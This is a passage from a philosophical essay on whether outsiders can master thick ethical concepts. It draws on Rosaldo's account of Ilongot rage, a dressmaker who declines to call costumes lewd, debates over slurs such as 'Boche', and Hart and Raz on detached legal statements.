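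*Liget* is less obviously a thick concept than *ihuma*, because a word for an emotion need not praise or blame anyone. But it was closely connected with what Ilongot men admired. Young men coveted the red hornbill earrings worn by those who had taken a head.

Older men told Renato in one sentence that they took heads because grief enraged them and they needed somewhere to carry their anger. In *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, Rosaldo (1989) recalls finding this too simple and looking for something deeper. In 1974 he suggested to an older man called Insan that a beheading cancelled out the death of a relative. Insan thought about it and said that somebody could perhaps think such a thing, but that the Ilongot did not. The theory therefore failed Harris's test for an emic account. Renato could have kept it as an etic explanation, but he found no support for it in Ilongot rituals, songs or boasts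 either.

In 1981, while the couple were working with another people in the Philippines, Michelle fell to her death from a cliff path. Renato was enraged as soon as he found her body. He wondered how she could abandon him and how she could have been so stupid as to fall. He grasped the force of what the older men had told him only then, some fourteen years after he first wrote it down, and concluded that they had meant exactly what they said. According to NPR, he understood the word itself later, in California, when he stopped his car by the side of the road and howled.

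Renato's own account suggests that an outsider can understand *liget* in part without suffering a terrible loss. In 1974 a man whose seventh child had just died converted to Christianity, and Renato assumed the man hoped to protect the rest of his family. An Ilongot friend snapped that Renato had missed the point. The government had made headhunting too dangerous, so the man needed another way to cope with his grief. Renato published this explanation in 1980, a year before Michelle died. When he reread it later, he found it so apt that he wondered how he could have written it without appreciating the man's rage.

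So he could already explain correctly what an Ilongot did, at least when a friend had corrected him. But he lacked a sense of how strong the rage was, so he could not quite believe the explanation was complete. Another fieldworker, with no such loss, might have taken the older men at their word. Michelle wrote her own book about the Ilongot, *Knowledge and Passion* (1980), without the experience her husband later had. Strathern, in *Taking heads*, describes it as essentially a translation of what the Ilongot said and did.

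Renato did not think his anger and the Ilongot's were the same, and compared them to two partly overlapping circles. He had vivid fantasies about an insurance agent who refused to treat Michelle's death as connected with her work, but he did not cut off the agent's head and celebrate. No Ilongot was in the car to tell him whether his howl was *liget*. Even if it was, it would have taught him more about the grief of older men than about young men, who longed to take a head for other reasons, or about the energy he had first taken the word to mean. His memory may also have shifted, since NPR describes the recording as one of his conversations with people he studied, while Rosaldo describes a recording of a headhunting celebration and writes of "rage" and "anger".

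He also used the case to criticize the style of anthropology that Geertz had made influential. Anthropologists tend to look for meaning where people have elaborate rituals and a great deal to say. The Ilongot said very little about the link between grief and killing, though it mattered enormously to them. An outsider who judges a concept's importance by how much people say about it may overlook the concepts they feel most strongly about.

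### Learning from people as well as about them

All these fieldworkers studied morality, but until recently few anthropologists made it a subject in its own right. Laidlaw (2017), in *Ethics / morality*, blames this partly on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who saw morality as the means by which a society gets its members to do what it requires. Anthropologists who followed him described the rules and asked how people came to obey them, but said less about people who doubt the rules or are torn between two things they value. Brandt and others called for a better approach, with little effect.

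This changed around 2000. According to Laidlaw, anthropologists turned to Aristotle, Wittgenstein, MacIntyre and Michel Foucault's later work, and he himself drew on Williams. Many took up virtue ethics, which studies thick concepts of good and bad character. Saba Mahmood and Charles Hirschkind, for example, wrote about Muslims trying to become more pious. On Durkheim's picture, an outsider could learn a people's morality much as she might learn their traffic laws. If ethical life includes doubt and striving, she also has to learn how people criticise themselves and what they hope to become.

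Anthropologists who study ethics disagree about what their subject includes. Veena Das looks for ethics in everyday life and distrusts claims to represent some extraordinary good. Critics suspect that this approach counts as ethical only what the researcher approves of. A fieldworker who limited the subject in that way would probably not have asked what headhunting meant to the Ilongot men who did it.

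In *The Subject of Virtue* (2014), Laidlaw argued that fieldworkers can learn from a people's ethics as well as about it. Briggs seems to have done so. The Utku assumed that feelings move people to act, so that social order depends on what people feel as well as what they show. Briggs came to think they were right about her own society as much as theirs. Renato Rosaldo wrote that what he had learned from the Ilongot helped him recognise his own rage, which he thought middle-class American culture tends to deny. In his journal he wished for "the Ilongot solution".

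Neither of them became an insider by learning in this way, and mastery doesn't require becoming one. Someone could know exactly how the Utku use *ihuma* and still conclude that they would be happier if they shouted occasionally. But an outsider who thinks her hosts might have something to teach her is less likely to dismiss what they tell her, the way Renato dismissed the older men's explanation when it struck him as too simple.

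### Whether hosts have to correct the outsider

Insan corrected Renato's theory, and Inuttiaq taught Briggs a word by reminding her of her own mistake. These cases raise the question of whether an outsider could master a thick concept if nobody ever corrected her.

Correction helps because an outsider's mistakes often come from assumptions she does not know she is making, so she cannot decide to check them. Briggs thought she was being good when she spoke up about the canoe. If she had just watched the Utku with one another, she might never have seen what happens when someone refuses a request outright, because they took such care to avoid it.

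But a fieldworker can also learn from corrections addressed to other people. Utku children have to learn these words too, and Briggs later studied how adults taught them. The adults would ask a child a playful but alarming question, such as why she didn't kill her baby brother, and then act out the possible consequences of her answer. A visitor sitting quietly in the tent could learn from the child's mistakes and from the laughter at a boy who cried.

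Corrections can mislead too. Hosts may hold a foreigner to a lower standard than they hold one another, or be too polite to mention her errors. She may also think they are objecting to her use of a word when they are objecting to her manners. A year without complaints does not show that an outsider has made no mistakes, as Briggs discovered from the letters.

Historians can't live among the people they study. Dixon, who studies the history of emotions, compares his work to an anthropologist's, though he notes that the people he studies have never ostracised him. A historian of duelling might conclude that a man who apologised before a duel had lost his honour, then find a letter in which his opponent's friends praise him for apologising. She learns from the letter that she was wrong, though nobody wrote it to correct her. Her main disadvantage compared with Briggs is that she can't ask about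 cases the letters don't mention.

Finally, suppose a visitor listened to the villagers so well for two years that she never misjudged a case. Nobody would have had reason to correct her, and it would be strange to say that she therefore lacked something a clumsier visitor had. The test is how she would respond to a correction. If the villagers told her that the girl's brother had carried the letters after all, and she still called the letters unchaste, we would begin to suspect that she had been applying her own concept, which had so far happened to agree with theirs.

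## Speakers who can use lewd, chaste or a slur and refuse to

Unlike fieldworkers, who have to learn their hosts' words, many people are outsiders to a concept in their own first language. Suppose a dressmaker sews costumes for her town's carnival, where a committee rejects anything it thinks lewd. She has lived in the town all her life and knows exactly how low a neckline the committee will allow. This year she tells a friend that the mermaid will pass and that the nun with the slit habit won't, and she is right about both. But she no longer sees anything wrong with sexual display, and she never calls a costume lewd. If a customer asks her whether one is lewd, she answers that the committee will think so.

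She can sort costumes, judge new ones, and see that a nervous new committee member is wrong to object to a bare elbow. She can also explain what the committee is afraid of. But she won't assert in her own voice that anything is lewd, and she wouldn't care if it were. She may have fully mastered "lewd" and decline to use it, or she may have lost part of the concept when she stopped sharing the town's disapproval.

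If "lewd" partly means that something is bad, she should think all the committee's verdicts of lewdness are false. If disapproval only accompanies the word, she can think many of those verdicts are true and still not want to repeat them.

A thick term is objectionable to a speaker who rejects the values behind it. *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (Väyrynen 2009) gives the example of Oscar Wilde, who was willing to call a story disgusting and horrible but said that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. People also avoid words for other reasons. An atheist may avoid "sinful" because she thinks there is no God to sin against, and someone who calls puppies cute may object to calling grown women cute. The dressmaker objects that the features that lead people to call a costume lewd do not make it bad at all.

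### From a description to a condemnation

In 1958 Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that a plain description can commit people to an evaluation, which Hare and other non-cognitivists denied. The argument that Eklund (2011) discusses in *What are Thick Concepts?* runs as follows, with its last step spelled out.

1. This behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
2. So it is rude.
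3. So it is bad in a way.

The last step seems safe because "rude" expresses disapproval. On the first step, Foot thought that if someone accepted the description but denied that the behaviour was rude, we would stare and ask him what sort of behaviour *was* rude. Her description needs some repair, because touchy people take offence at polite remarks, and changing it to "justified offence" would mean it was no longer neutral. But Eklund thinks describing a single, flagrantly rude act in detail could avoid this problem.

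Hare replied in 1963 with an argument that used a slur for Germans. In a version with the old slur "Boche", someone argues that Schmidt is a native of Germany, so he is a Boche, so he deserves contempt. Hare thought this had the same form as Foot's argument, but nobody has to accept it. People who don't despise Germans just call Schmidt a German. Hare thought a speaker could treat "rude" similarly by saying it in a flat voice, which would give the word the kind of neutral equivalent that McDowell's observer needs.

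The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers doubt that slurs are evaluative in the same way as thick terms. "Lewd" gives Hare a stronger parallel than slurs do, because it seems to be the same sort of word as "rude". The parallel argument is that the nun costume is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, and so it is bad in a way. The dressmaker accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion, and it is hard to find any inconsistency in her position. So at least one of the steps must fail, and presumably the same step fails in the argument about rudeness.

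It is less clear which step that is. Foot had an answer to people who merely avoid a word. Someone who hates the word "prune" may insist on "dried plum", but what is in the bowl is still a prune. Similarly, the dressmaker's silence does not show that the nun isn't lewd. But if both steps were sound, the costume would also be bad whether or not she mentioned it, since "the facts don't change", as Eklund puts it.

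Foot allowed that a man might reject the whole practice of praise and blame behind "rude". She thought disputes with him over rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin". That may be true of a man with no interest in etiquette, but the dressmaker argues with the committee every year and sometimes wins.

### Whether anything is lewd

Allan Gibbard, who also rejects the prudish outlook behind "lewd", defined the word by a feeling he called L-censoriousness, which he described as the outraged shock and censure that go with finding something lewd. According to Eklund, Gibbard holds that to call an act lewd is to say that the agent warrants this feeling because she has gone beyond certain limits on sexual display. Going beyond those limits must generally warrant the feeling, specifically because the display is sexual.

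The analysis explains how two committee members can disagree about the mermaid, since they may agree that there are limits but put them in different places. It also suggests that a stranger to the word would have to learn what feeling goes with it. Gibbard identified that feeling as the one that goes with finding things lewd, so his definition would be of little use to somebody who had never come across the feeling. The dressmaker has come across it, having seen it on the chairman's face every spring.

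A speaker who refuses to call anything lewd may think that the censorious feeling Gibbard ties to the word is never warranted. If she is right, his analysis implies that nothing is lewd. Gibbard held that speakers can use the word properly only if they accept that there are limits on sexual display and that passing them warrants this feeling. Eklund objects that this leaves open whether what those speakers say is true. He thinks some behaviour plainly is lewd, whatever one's view of sexual display, and that a good theory should also explain why people who reject the outlook behind the word find it awkward to say so.

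Väyrynen adds that people who object to "chaste" are not usually willing to say "No one is chaste" either. Their objection to the word is different from denying that Bigfoot exists. Some objectors would probably say that nothing is lewd, just as atheists sometimes say there is no such thing as blasphemy. But an atheist may say this because of her beliefs about God, and the dressmaker has no comparable reason.

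### What objectors avoid saying

Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning, a view he develops in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). He holds that "lewd" conveys something about sexual display, though there may be no neutral phrase for exactly what it conveys. Speakers normally take the disapproval for granted, and hearers pick it up because they know that most people who use the word disapprove.

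His main evidence comes from denials, questions and conditionals. The dressmaker avoids saying "The nun isn't lewd", because people would think that she was defending the nun by the committee's standards and that a more daring costume would shock her. If "lewd" meant "overtly sexual and therefore bad", she should be glad to say it, since she denies that the costume is bad. She also avoids asking whether the nun is lewd, or saying that if it is, the newspapers will make a fuss.

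The speaker doesn't assert that the nun is lewd in any of these remarks. Yet the disapproval seems to remain, though it should disappear if it were part of what the speaker denied, asked or supposed. Information that speakers take for granted often remains in the same way. Someone who asks whether the mayor has stopped drinking conveys that he used to drink, and so does someone who denies that he has stopped.

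The dressmaker can say "It isn't *lewd*, it's *sexy*" with the right stress, but then she is objecting to the word. Similarly, someone who says "He's not rich, he's filthy rich" isn't really denying that the man is rich.

Väyrynen also relies on remarks in which a speaker sets the disapproval aside. Eklund's review of the book, *Thickness and Evaluation* (2014), repeats one about a Madonna concert, in which the speaker says that whether or not the show is lewd, nothing about its sexual explicitness is bad. This sounds acceptable, but it should sound contradictory if lewd shows were bad by definition. Blackburn had already imagined someone complaining that last year's carnival wasn't lewd enough.

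Setting aside the descriptive part of a word's meaning casts much more doubt on whether a speaker understands it than setting aside the evaluative part. If the dressmaker said that the mermaid might well be lewd although it had nothing to do with sex, we would doubt that she understood the word, whereas if she said that it might well be lewd but was none the worse for that, we would more likely conclude that she disagreed with the committee.

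Someone might learn "lewd", use it for years, and then decide that she was evaluating things wrongly all along. Väyrynen thinks that she need not have lost the concept, any more than the village woman had to lose hers when she stopped believing in chastity. He also sees no obstacle in principle to her becoming fairly good at predicting what other people will call lewd. So on his view, the dressmaker has everything the meaning of the word requires.

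### Keeping the evaluation in the meaning

Brent Kyle defends the opposing view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* (2013) and explains the objectors' reluctance. Saying that someone isn't happy usually suggests that she is unhappy, and saying that she isn't chaste likewise suggests that she is unchaste, which an objector does not want to suggest of anybody. Using the word in a question or a conditional suggests that the speaker thinks the woman might be chaste. An objector who has concluded that sexual restraint is never good in itself will think that nobody could be chaste, so she will avoid those uses too.

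In *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents*, Felka and Franzén offer a single explanation. Speakers normally make the most informative statement they can. If the dressmaker thought nothing could be lewd, saying so would be more informative than saying only that the nun isn't. So if she mentions only the nun, people will infer that she thinks other things are lewd. Felka and Franzén conclude that the evidence from denials and conditionals doesn't settle where the evaluation belongs.

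This seems right, but their explanation works only if objectors really think that nothing is lewd. If someone pressed the dressmaker, she might answer, "All right, nothing is lewd," which would fit their explanation well, or "Fine, the nun is lewd, and I like it," which would fit Väyrynen's account better. Both answers seem natural, and different speakers may give different ones.

In his review, Eklund objects that if Väyrynen's argument shows that "lewd" is not evaluative in meaning, a parallel argument shows the same about "good". Someone who thinks that the notions of good and bad belong to a defective ideology and should be replaced would refuse to say that giving to charity is good, and would be just as unwilling to deny it or ask about it. Eklund would rather say that "good" is evaluative in meaning and that people who use it without reservation also convey approval of that way of valuing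 things. This person's reluctance would then concern only that approval. Väyrynen prefers to explain the reluctance with one kind of evaluation instead of two, but Eklund replies that if "good" needs two anyway, it is reasonable to allow two for "lewd".

Another of Eklund's proposals matters more for the dressmaker. He thinks a principle can help give a word its meaning even if the principle is false and competent speakers reject it. "Lewd things are bad" might be such a principle. The evaluation would then be part of the word's meaning, as Kyle holds, but the dressmaker could reject the principle and still be fully competent. So deciding whether the evaluation is part of the meaning would not by itself settle whether she has lost anything.

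### Whether speakers can take the evaluation back

These arguments rely heavily on philosophers' own sense of what sounds odd. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested the judgments of other English speakers. In their experiment, a speaker calls Amy rude, then adds that she isn't saying anything negative about Amy by this. If the evaluation is only a conversational suggestion, the speaker should be able to take it back, just as someone can say "I ate some of the cookies" and add that they may have eaten them all. If the evaluation is part of the meaning, she should seem to contradict herself, as she would if she called something a couch but denied saying that it was furniture.

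Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 people online, taught them what a contradiction is, and excluded 89 who failed the training. The remaining 779 each read statements of one type and rated how far the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). There were six negative thick terms, such as "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, such as "honest" and "generous".

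| What the speaker took back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning, as with "couch" | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term, of behaviour | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term, of character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term, of character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term, of behaviour | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that holds in most contexts, as with "some" | 3.04 |
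| A suggestion that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |

Neither prediction was exactly right, but thick terms scored much closer to "couch" than to "some". The negative terms did not differ significantly from the ordinary parts of meaning. Scores for individual words ranged from 8.05 for cruel behaviour to 5.12 for honest behaviour. Willemsen and Reuter concluded that their results favour treating the evaluation as part of a word's meaning, but noted that some other accounts also predict that speakers can't easily take it back.

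Väyrynen's is one of those accounts. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he agrees that it sounds bad to call something selfish and then simply deny that one meant anything negative. His evidence comes from less direct remarks, such as the one about the Madonna concert, and the experiment did not include remarks of that kind. Willemsen and Reuter also left out religious and sexual words because people disagree about the values behind them. So the study provides little evidence about the dressmaker. Its participants presumably thought that cruelty is bad, and people who share an evaluation may find it hard to imagine a speaker who uses the word without it.

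Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues examined the difference between positive and negative words in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (2024). This time 700 English speakers each judged one statement in which the speaker said she meant nothing positive or negative and was using the word "in a fully neutral way". Ratings for negative thick terms were again well above the middle of the scale. Positive thick terms averaged 4.90, but few people gave ratings near the middle. The most common answers were 1 (no contradiction) and 9 (a flat contradiction).

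The researchers explain this difference by what people expect of each other. If Tom gives back the extra change, a neighbour may call him honest and mean only that he behaved as anyone should. People aren't expected to be even somewhat cruel, so "cruel" has no such use. In a second experiment, with 340 participants, negative behaviour departed further from people's expectations than positive behaviour did. In a third, participants took a positive word to express little or no praise when the behaviour only met an expectation.

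This may help explain why the dressmaker stays silent instead of calling the nun lewd and adding a disclaimer. "Lewd" is a negative word, so her listeners might not believe she meant it neutrally, though none of these experiments tested the word.

The results are weaker evidence about meaning. Participants also judged statements with thin words, and "good", "great" and "ideal" averaged only 5.57. Many people apparently accept that a speaker can call something good completely neutrally. If so, their accepting the same about "honest" can't show that evaluation isn't part of that word's meaning, unless it also isn't part of the meaning of "good".

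### "Boche" and the people who understand it

Slurs raise the question of competence more starkly, because most people who understand a slur refuse to use it. In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), Michael Dummett discussed "Boche", a slur for Germans current around the First World War. He described its meaning by two rules of inference. The first allows a speaker to infer that a German is a Boche, and the second allows her to infer that a Boche is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. People reject the word because they don't want to infer cruelty from German nationality.

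The rules describe the xenophobe's use well, but some philosophers also hold that to understand a word is to be willing to reason by its rules. Timothy Williamson objected that he understood "Boche" perfectly well and had no inclination to reason that way. He found xenophobic abuse offensive because he understood it. Accepting the rules would not make a learner understand the word any better than he did.

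A defender of the rules could make the weaker claim that a competent speaker must know them, as someone may know the rules of a card game she refuses to play. This is much more plausible, and it also fits the dressmaker, who knows what people in her town infer when they judge a costume lewd. But an outsider can also know that other people draw these inferences.

Williamson held that "Boche" is true of exactly the same people as "German", and that speakers convey the insult by a linguistic convention without strictly asserting it. Similarly, "poor but honest" is true of the same people as "poor and honest", although "but" suggests a contrast. On this view, a xenophobe who calls Schmidt a Boche says something true about Schmidt's nationality and conveys something false about Germans. To understand him, a listener has to recognize both claims, but believing the false one does not add to that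 understanding.

In *Slurring Perspectives* (2013), Elisabeth Camp argued that a speaker who uses a slur signals allegiance to a perspective, which is more than a single belief or feeling. It is a habitual way of thinking about a group that emphasizes some of its supposed features and uses them to explain the rest. No short list of rules would include every thought that a perspective invites. For example, someone who calls Schmidt a Boche may be inviting others to see his punctuality as a sign of militarism and his politeness as a trick.

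Camp also held that hearers can't fully control whether a slur's perspective comes to mind. Someone who knows the language and culture well may find herself thinking of it when she hears the slur, however much she hates it, and this can make her feel complicit. That would help explain why many people avoid even quoting slurs. It also means that a person can know a slur's perspective from the inside without any loyalty to it, as Williams's ethnographer knows her hosts' values. Someone who had only found "Boche" in a dictionary would know whom it applied to and that it was insulting, but might not follow a joke that depended on it.

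The dictionary reader can get that far because "Boche" has a neutral counterpart, "German". Felka and Franzén point out that most thick terms have no such counterpart. One can roughly paraphrase the descriptive side of "generous" or "lewd", but can barely do so for "noble" or "heroic". Eklund is more inclined to compare slurs with thick terms, since people who reject a word of either kind avoid it even when denying that it applies, but he too thinks the two kinds differ.

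Felka and Franzén offer a further test using the verb "find". We can say "I find the Norwegian teacher nice", but "I find the nice teacher Norwegian" sounds wrong, even though it conveys the same good opinion of the teacher. They argue that "find" needs an evaluation in the main content of what follows it, not just in the background. "I find Mick lewd" sounds fine, but replacing "lewd" with a slur for Germans does not. They take this to show that the evaluation is part of the main content of thick terms but may be in the background with slurs. They do not claim to have refuted Väyrynen, whose explanation relies on how people converse rather than on a convention attached to the word.

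So a person who refuses to say "Boche" can easily know whom others would apply it to, but this is poor evidence that outsiders can master thick terms. The dressmaker's case is better evidence. She could not have predicted from the description "overt sexual display" that the nun costume would fail and the mermaid costume would pass, since both are meant to be sexy. She had to know that the committee would tolerate much more from a fairy-tale creature than from a nun.

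The dressmaker might still be an imperfect judge if, as Eklund suggests is possible, only people with a certain outlook can pick out lewdness directly, and everyone else refers to it by using a word that those people keep in use. He notes that this could be true even if Väyrynen is right about what the word means. The dressmaker might then be relying on the committee much as Burge's patient relies on his doctor. A costume that divided the committee would help to show whether she was. If she could only wait for the vote, she would be deferring to its members. But suppose one of them objected to a Lady Godiva in a flesh-coloured body stocking, and the dressmaker reminded him that he had passed an Adam and Eve in the same material the year before. If he withdrew his objection, she would have corrected his judgment of what counts as lewd, even though she refuses to use the word herself.

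## Hart and Raz on stating rules one does not accept

The dressmaker can tell a committee member what his own standards allow, although she does not accept them. Similarly, a lawyer may think a country's laws are wicked and still tell a client what he must do under them. Legal philosophers have tried to explain what the lawyer means by "must", and their answers may also help explain what an outsider means by "chaste".

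### Two people watching a traffic light

Most of this discussion goes back to H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter "Sovereign and Subject", Hart compared a group that usually goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups have a regular pattern of behaviour, but only the churchgoers are following a rule. Nobody needs to mind if a cinemagoer stays at home, but if a man keeps his hat on in church, the others criticise him and regard his keeping it on as a good reason for the criticism.

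Hart said that people take the internal point of view towards a rule when they accept it as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising other people's. Chess players, for example, move the queen in the same way and also have views about how everybody should move it. Hart denied that accepting a rule is a matter of feeling bound by it. A chess player may feel no compulsion, but she will object if her opponent moves a queen like a knight, and will take back her own move if she makes the same mistake.

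In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart described two kinds of observer who do not accept a group's rules. One kind records only how people regularly behave and what happens to those who behave differently. After watching a busy street, he can say that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, just as he can say that clouds probably mean rain. He might learn enough to live among these people without getting into trouble. But his account leaves out that the drivers see the red light as a signal *to* stop, and so as a reason for stopping. If a driver goes through a red light at three in the morning and nobody sees her, he can say only that hostile reactions are unlikely, while any other driver could tell him that she broke a rule.

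Hart used a similar case against theorists who thought that having an obligation just means being likely to suffer for disobedience. A man who has bribed the police and the court may have nothing to fear if he fails to report for military service, but he still has an obligation to report.

The other kind of observer reports that the group accepts the rule. He can say that drivers treat a red light as a reason to stop and that they blame those who don't, even if he thinks traffic lights are a foolish invention. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements*, calls this kind of report a "moderate" external statement and calls predictions about the traffic "radical" ones. According to *H. L. A. Hart*, an article on Hart's philosophy, legal theorists typically take the moderate position, while the officials who run a legal system typically take the internal point of view.

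Ronald Dworkin later objected that a theorist who stays outside cannot give an adequate account of how law looks to those inside it. Hart answered in a *Postscript* to his book that a theorist must be able to put himself in an insider's place, but can do so without endorsing what the insider accepts. Williams said something similar about the ethnographer. McDowell's observer, who records usage without asking what people care about, is more like the man who only watches the traffic, though his job is harder because anyone can see whether a light is red.

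Hart also noticed that someone who only predicts hostile reactions sees the rules much like members of the group who obey just to stay out of trouble. Such members say "I was obliged to", as a man might after handing his money to a gunman, and don't need the phrase "I had an obligation to". The dressmaker also rejects the committee's standards, but she understands far more about them than what will anger its members. So people who reject a rule can differ greatly in how well they understand it.

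### The vegetarian's friend

Neither of Hart's observers gives anyone advice. Suppose a vegetarian is about to help herself to a salad, and a friend who eats meat says, "You shouldn't eat that, it has bacon in it." He is telling her what to do, but he sees nothing wrong with eating bacon. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called this a detached statement. Another vegetarian who said the same words would normally be making a committed statement, because she accepts the rule against eating meat herself.

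McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, discusses another of Raz's examples. An Orthodox Jew who does not know his religion well asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him, but both know that the friend is not saying what he himself thinks the man ought to do. *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law* (Mullins 2017) gives a similar example. A lawyer can tell a doctor that he has an obligation not to provide an abortion, even if she thinks the law against it is wicked.

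A detached statement differs from a report of what other people believe. Suppose only the Catholic expert has noticed that his friend's whole congregation has misread a passage. He can correctly tell his friend that he must fast on a certain day, although no Orthodox Jew he knows believes it. If his statement were only a report of their beliefs, it would be false.

It is less clear whether a detached statement is a kind of conditional, such as "If vegetarians are right, you shouldn't eat that". Carpentier explains that Raz denied this, pointing out that detached statements have the same grammar as committed ones. Raz thought that people use them to speak *on the assumption* that a rule is valid, rather than to say what follows *if* it is. McBride nevertheless analyses them as "wide-scope" conditionals, in which "ought" governs the whole of "if you are a vegetarian, you don't eat this". The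 woman could then comply either by not eating the salad or by giving up vegetarianism.

This wording has an advantage over the simpler "If you are a vegetarian, you ought not to eat this". The friend is a vegetarian, so anyone who accepts the simpler conditional has to conclude that she ought not to eat the salad, which is more than the meat-eater believes. But the more complex wording is a strange thing to say to a friend at dinner, since he isn't reminding her that she could give up vegetarianism. This disagreement matters little for an outsider, because on either view she has to know what the rule requires before she can give good advice.

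Raz developed the idea partly to make sense of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that legal scholars can describe the law by saying what people ought to do under it, without giving orders. Carpentier recounts how Hart visited Kelsen in Berkeley and suggested that such scholars only mention the word "ought", as if in quotation marks. Kelsen would not accept this. Hart then thought of a prison camp where a German officer gives an order and an interpreter tells the English prisoners, "Stand up!" The interpreter is using these words, not mentioning them, but the order is not his. Eugenio Bulygin objected that an interpreter does not describe what he translates. Hart eventually accepted Raz's category of detached statements, though somewhat reluctantly, according to Carpentier.

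This category gives outsiders an option missing from Williams's example of school slang, in which an outsider either pretends to belong to the school or quotes someone who does. A visitor to the village can warn a newly arrived girl that hiding letters in a wall would be unchaste without doing either. The visitor can use the villagers' word without quotation marks, and if the girl knows the visitor's views, she will not assume that the visitor believes in chastity.

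### What the lawyer means by "must"

Detached statements are hard to explain if committed ones express acceptance as part of their meaning. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart wrote that people who say "It is the law that …" in the usual way show that they accept the standards by which their system identifies its laws. Toh (2007), in *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability*, takes Hart to mean that part of what someone does in making an internal legal statement is express acceptance of a set of norms. The lawyer who thinks the abortion law wicked doesn't accept such norms. It seems that she must either be insincere or mean something different by "obligation" from what a judge means. Raz criticized Hart in this way.

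Toh argued that Hart's theory, or one like it, can deal with detached statements. Such a theory could perhaps treat the lawyer as simulating acceptance of the law. Mullins finds it plausible that people who make detached statements reason as if they endorsed the rules, though he does not argue for this. Simulated acceptance is also much like the "feigned" identification that Williams attributed to the ethnographer. It would explain why the lawyer isn't committed to the law, but it doesn't so easily explain how her advice can be true. An actor who shouts on stage that the castle is on fire hasn't told the audience anything, but a client can fairly complain if his lawyer's advice turns out to be false.

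Finlay and Plunkett (2018), in *Quasi-Expressivism about Statements of Law*, reply to Toh that acceptance is not part of what legal statements mean. On their view, to say that something is the law in New Zealand is to say that it meets the criteria for being a law there. This may be true whatever the speaker thinks of New Zealand, just as it may be true that the rules of Monopoly permit a certain move. People who talk about the law usually convey that they accept it, but they do so by making the statement in a certain context. A speaker who says which standard she has in mind tends not to convey that she accepts it. For example, someone who tells you what you ought to do "in order to poison your enemy without detection" has not shown that she favours poisoning him.

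Mullins reaches a similar conclusion from linguistics. Many linguists think "ought" has one meaning everywhere and the context determines which rules are relevant. When a baseball pitcher has thrown four balls, a spectator who says it ought to be a walk is right because of the rules of baseball, even if he thinks they are silly. Mullins holds that using such words normally suggests that the speaker endorses the rules, but that she can cancel the suggestion explicitly, by saying that it is the law and the law is a disgrace. The dinner with the salad shows that the context can also cancel it.

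The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro called Raz's account "mysterious" because it seemed to require that a detached statement and a committed one could express the same proposition yet be true under different conditions. Mullins can avoid this problem. On his account, the lawyer and a judge who believes in the law say the same thing about the doctor's obligation, and both are right. They differ only in what they convey about themselves. This explains legal advice well without requiring the lawyer to pretend anything, though pretending may help her work out what the law is.

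### From law to chastity

Enoch and Toh (2013), in *Legal as a Thick Concept*, propose that "legally valid" is a thick concept, with both descriptive and normative content. They wanted to explain law, particularly the difference between internal and external legal statements, but the comparison may also help explain other thick concepts. If calling a rule legally valid is like calling a girl chaste, and lawyers can call a rule valid without accepting it, then outsiders should be able to call a girl chaste without accepting the community's view of chastity.

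However, thick ethical terms differ from legal ones in some ways. A speaker can easily say that something is the law and that the law is a disgrace. It is harder to call someone cruel and then take back the criticism, as Willemsen and Reuter found. The dressmaker would rather not say "lewd", even to deny that a costume is lewd. Speakers can also use the word "legally" to show whose standards they are applying. English has no adverb for the standards of one village, so an outsider has to say something like "From their point of view, that was chaste".

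A visitor's remark that a wife behaved chastely "from the villagers' point of view" sounds like a detached statement, but it can also mean only that the villagers think she did. When a false rumour has turned the whole village against the wife, however, the visitor can say, "From their point of view she behaved chastely, though nobody here realises it." If the visitor were only reporting the villagers' opinion, she would be contradicting herself. She must mean that the wife met the villagers' standards, so detached statements can be made with "chaste".

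The visitor needs to know more than the vegetarian's friend does to reliably make true statements from a viewpoint he does not share. The friend only has to know that bacon is meat, which McDowell's observer could have found out without asking why anyone objects to eating it. If the salad had contained cheese made with rennet from a calf's stomach, knowing what the vegetarian objected to would have helped the friend, but even then he could have asked her for a list of foods she avoids.

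The lawyer can consult statutes and court decisions. Hart described a society without such institutions. People who were unsure what a rule required would have no authoritative text or official to consult, and disputes about whether someone had broken a rule might never end. He thought that only a small community, closely knit by kinship and belief, could live successfully in this way. The village is such a community where chastity is concerned. When the first love letters appeared, the visitor could not look up whether they were unchaste, and no villager had the authority to decide the matter for everyone else.

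Raz's examples therefore support only part of what Williams claimed. They show that a person can say what a standard requires without accepting it, but not that she can *work out* what an unwritten standard requires in new cases without accepting it, because the speakers in these examples have an easy rule or an expert's knowledge of texts. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the dressmaker's successes with the committee.

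But lawyers can't always determine the law by looking it up. Hart acknowledged that in some countries, including the United States, the criteria for what counts as law may include principles of justice or other moral values. Dworkin went further, arguing that to say what the law is, one must find the principles that both fit a system's settled law and best justify it. If he was right, a lawyer who detests the system still has to consider how someone could best justify it, which makes her task much more like the visitor's.

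Hart replied that a theorist could record the judges' evaluations. "Description may still be description, even when what is described is an evaluation," he wrote. That is true of evaluations the judges have already made, but a lawyer advising on a new case has none to record. She must either predict what the judges will say or reason towards a verdict on their behalf. The visitor was in the same position with the letters. If the visitor can reason as the villagers do while keeping her own opinion to herself, a lawyer can presumably reason from principles of justice she rejects.

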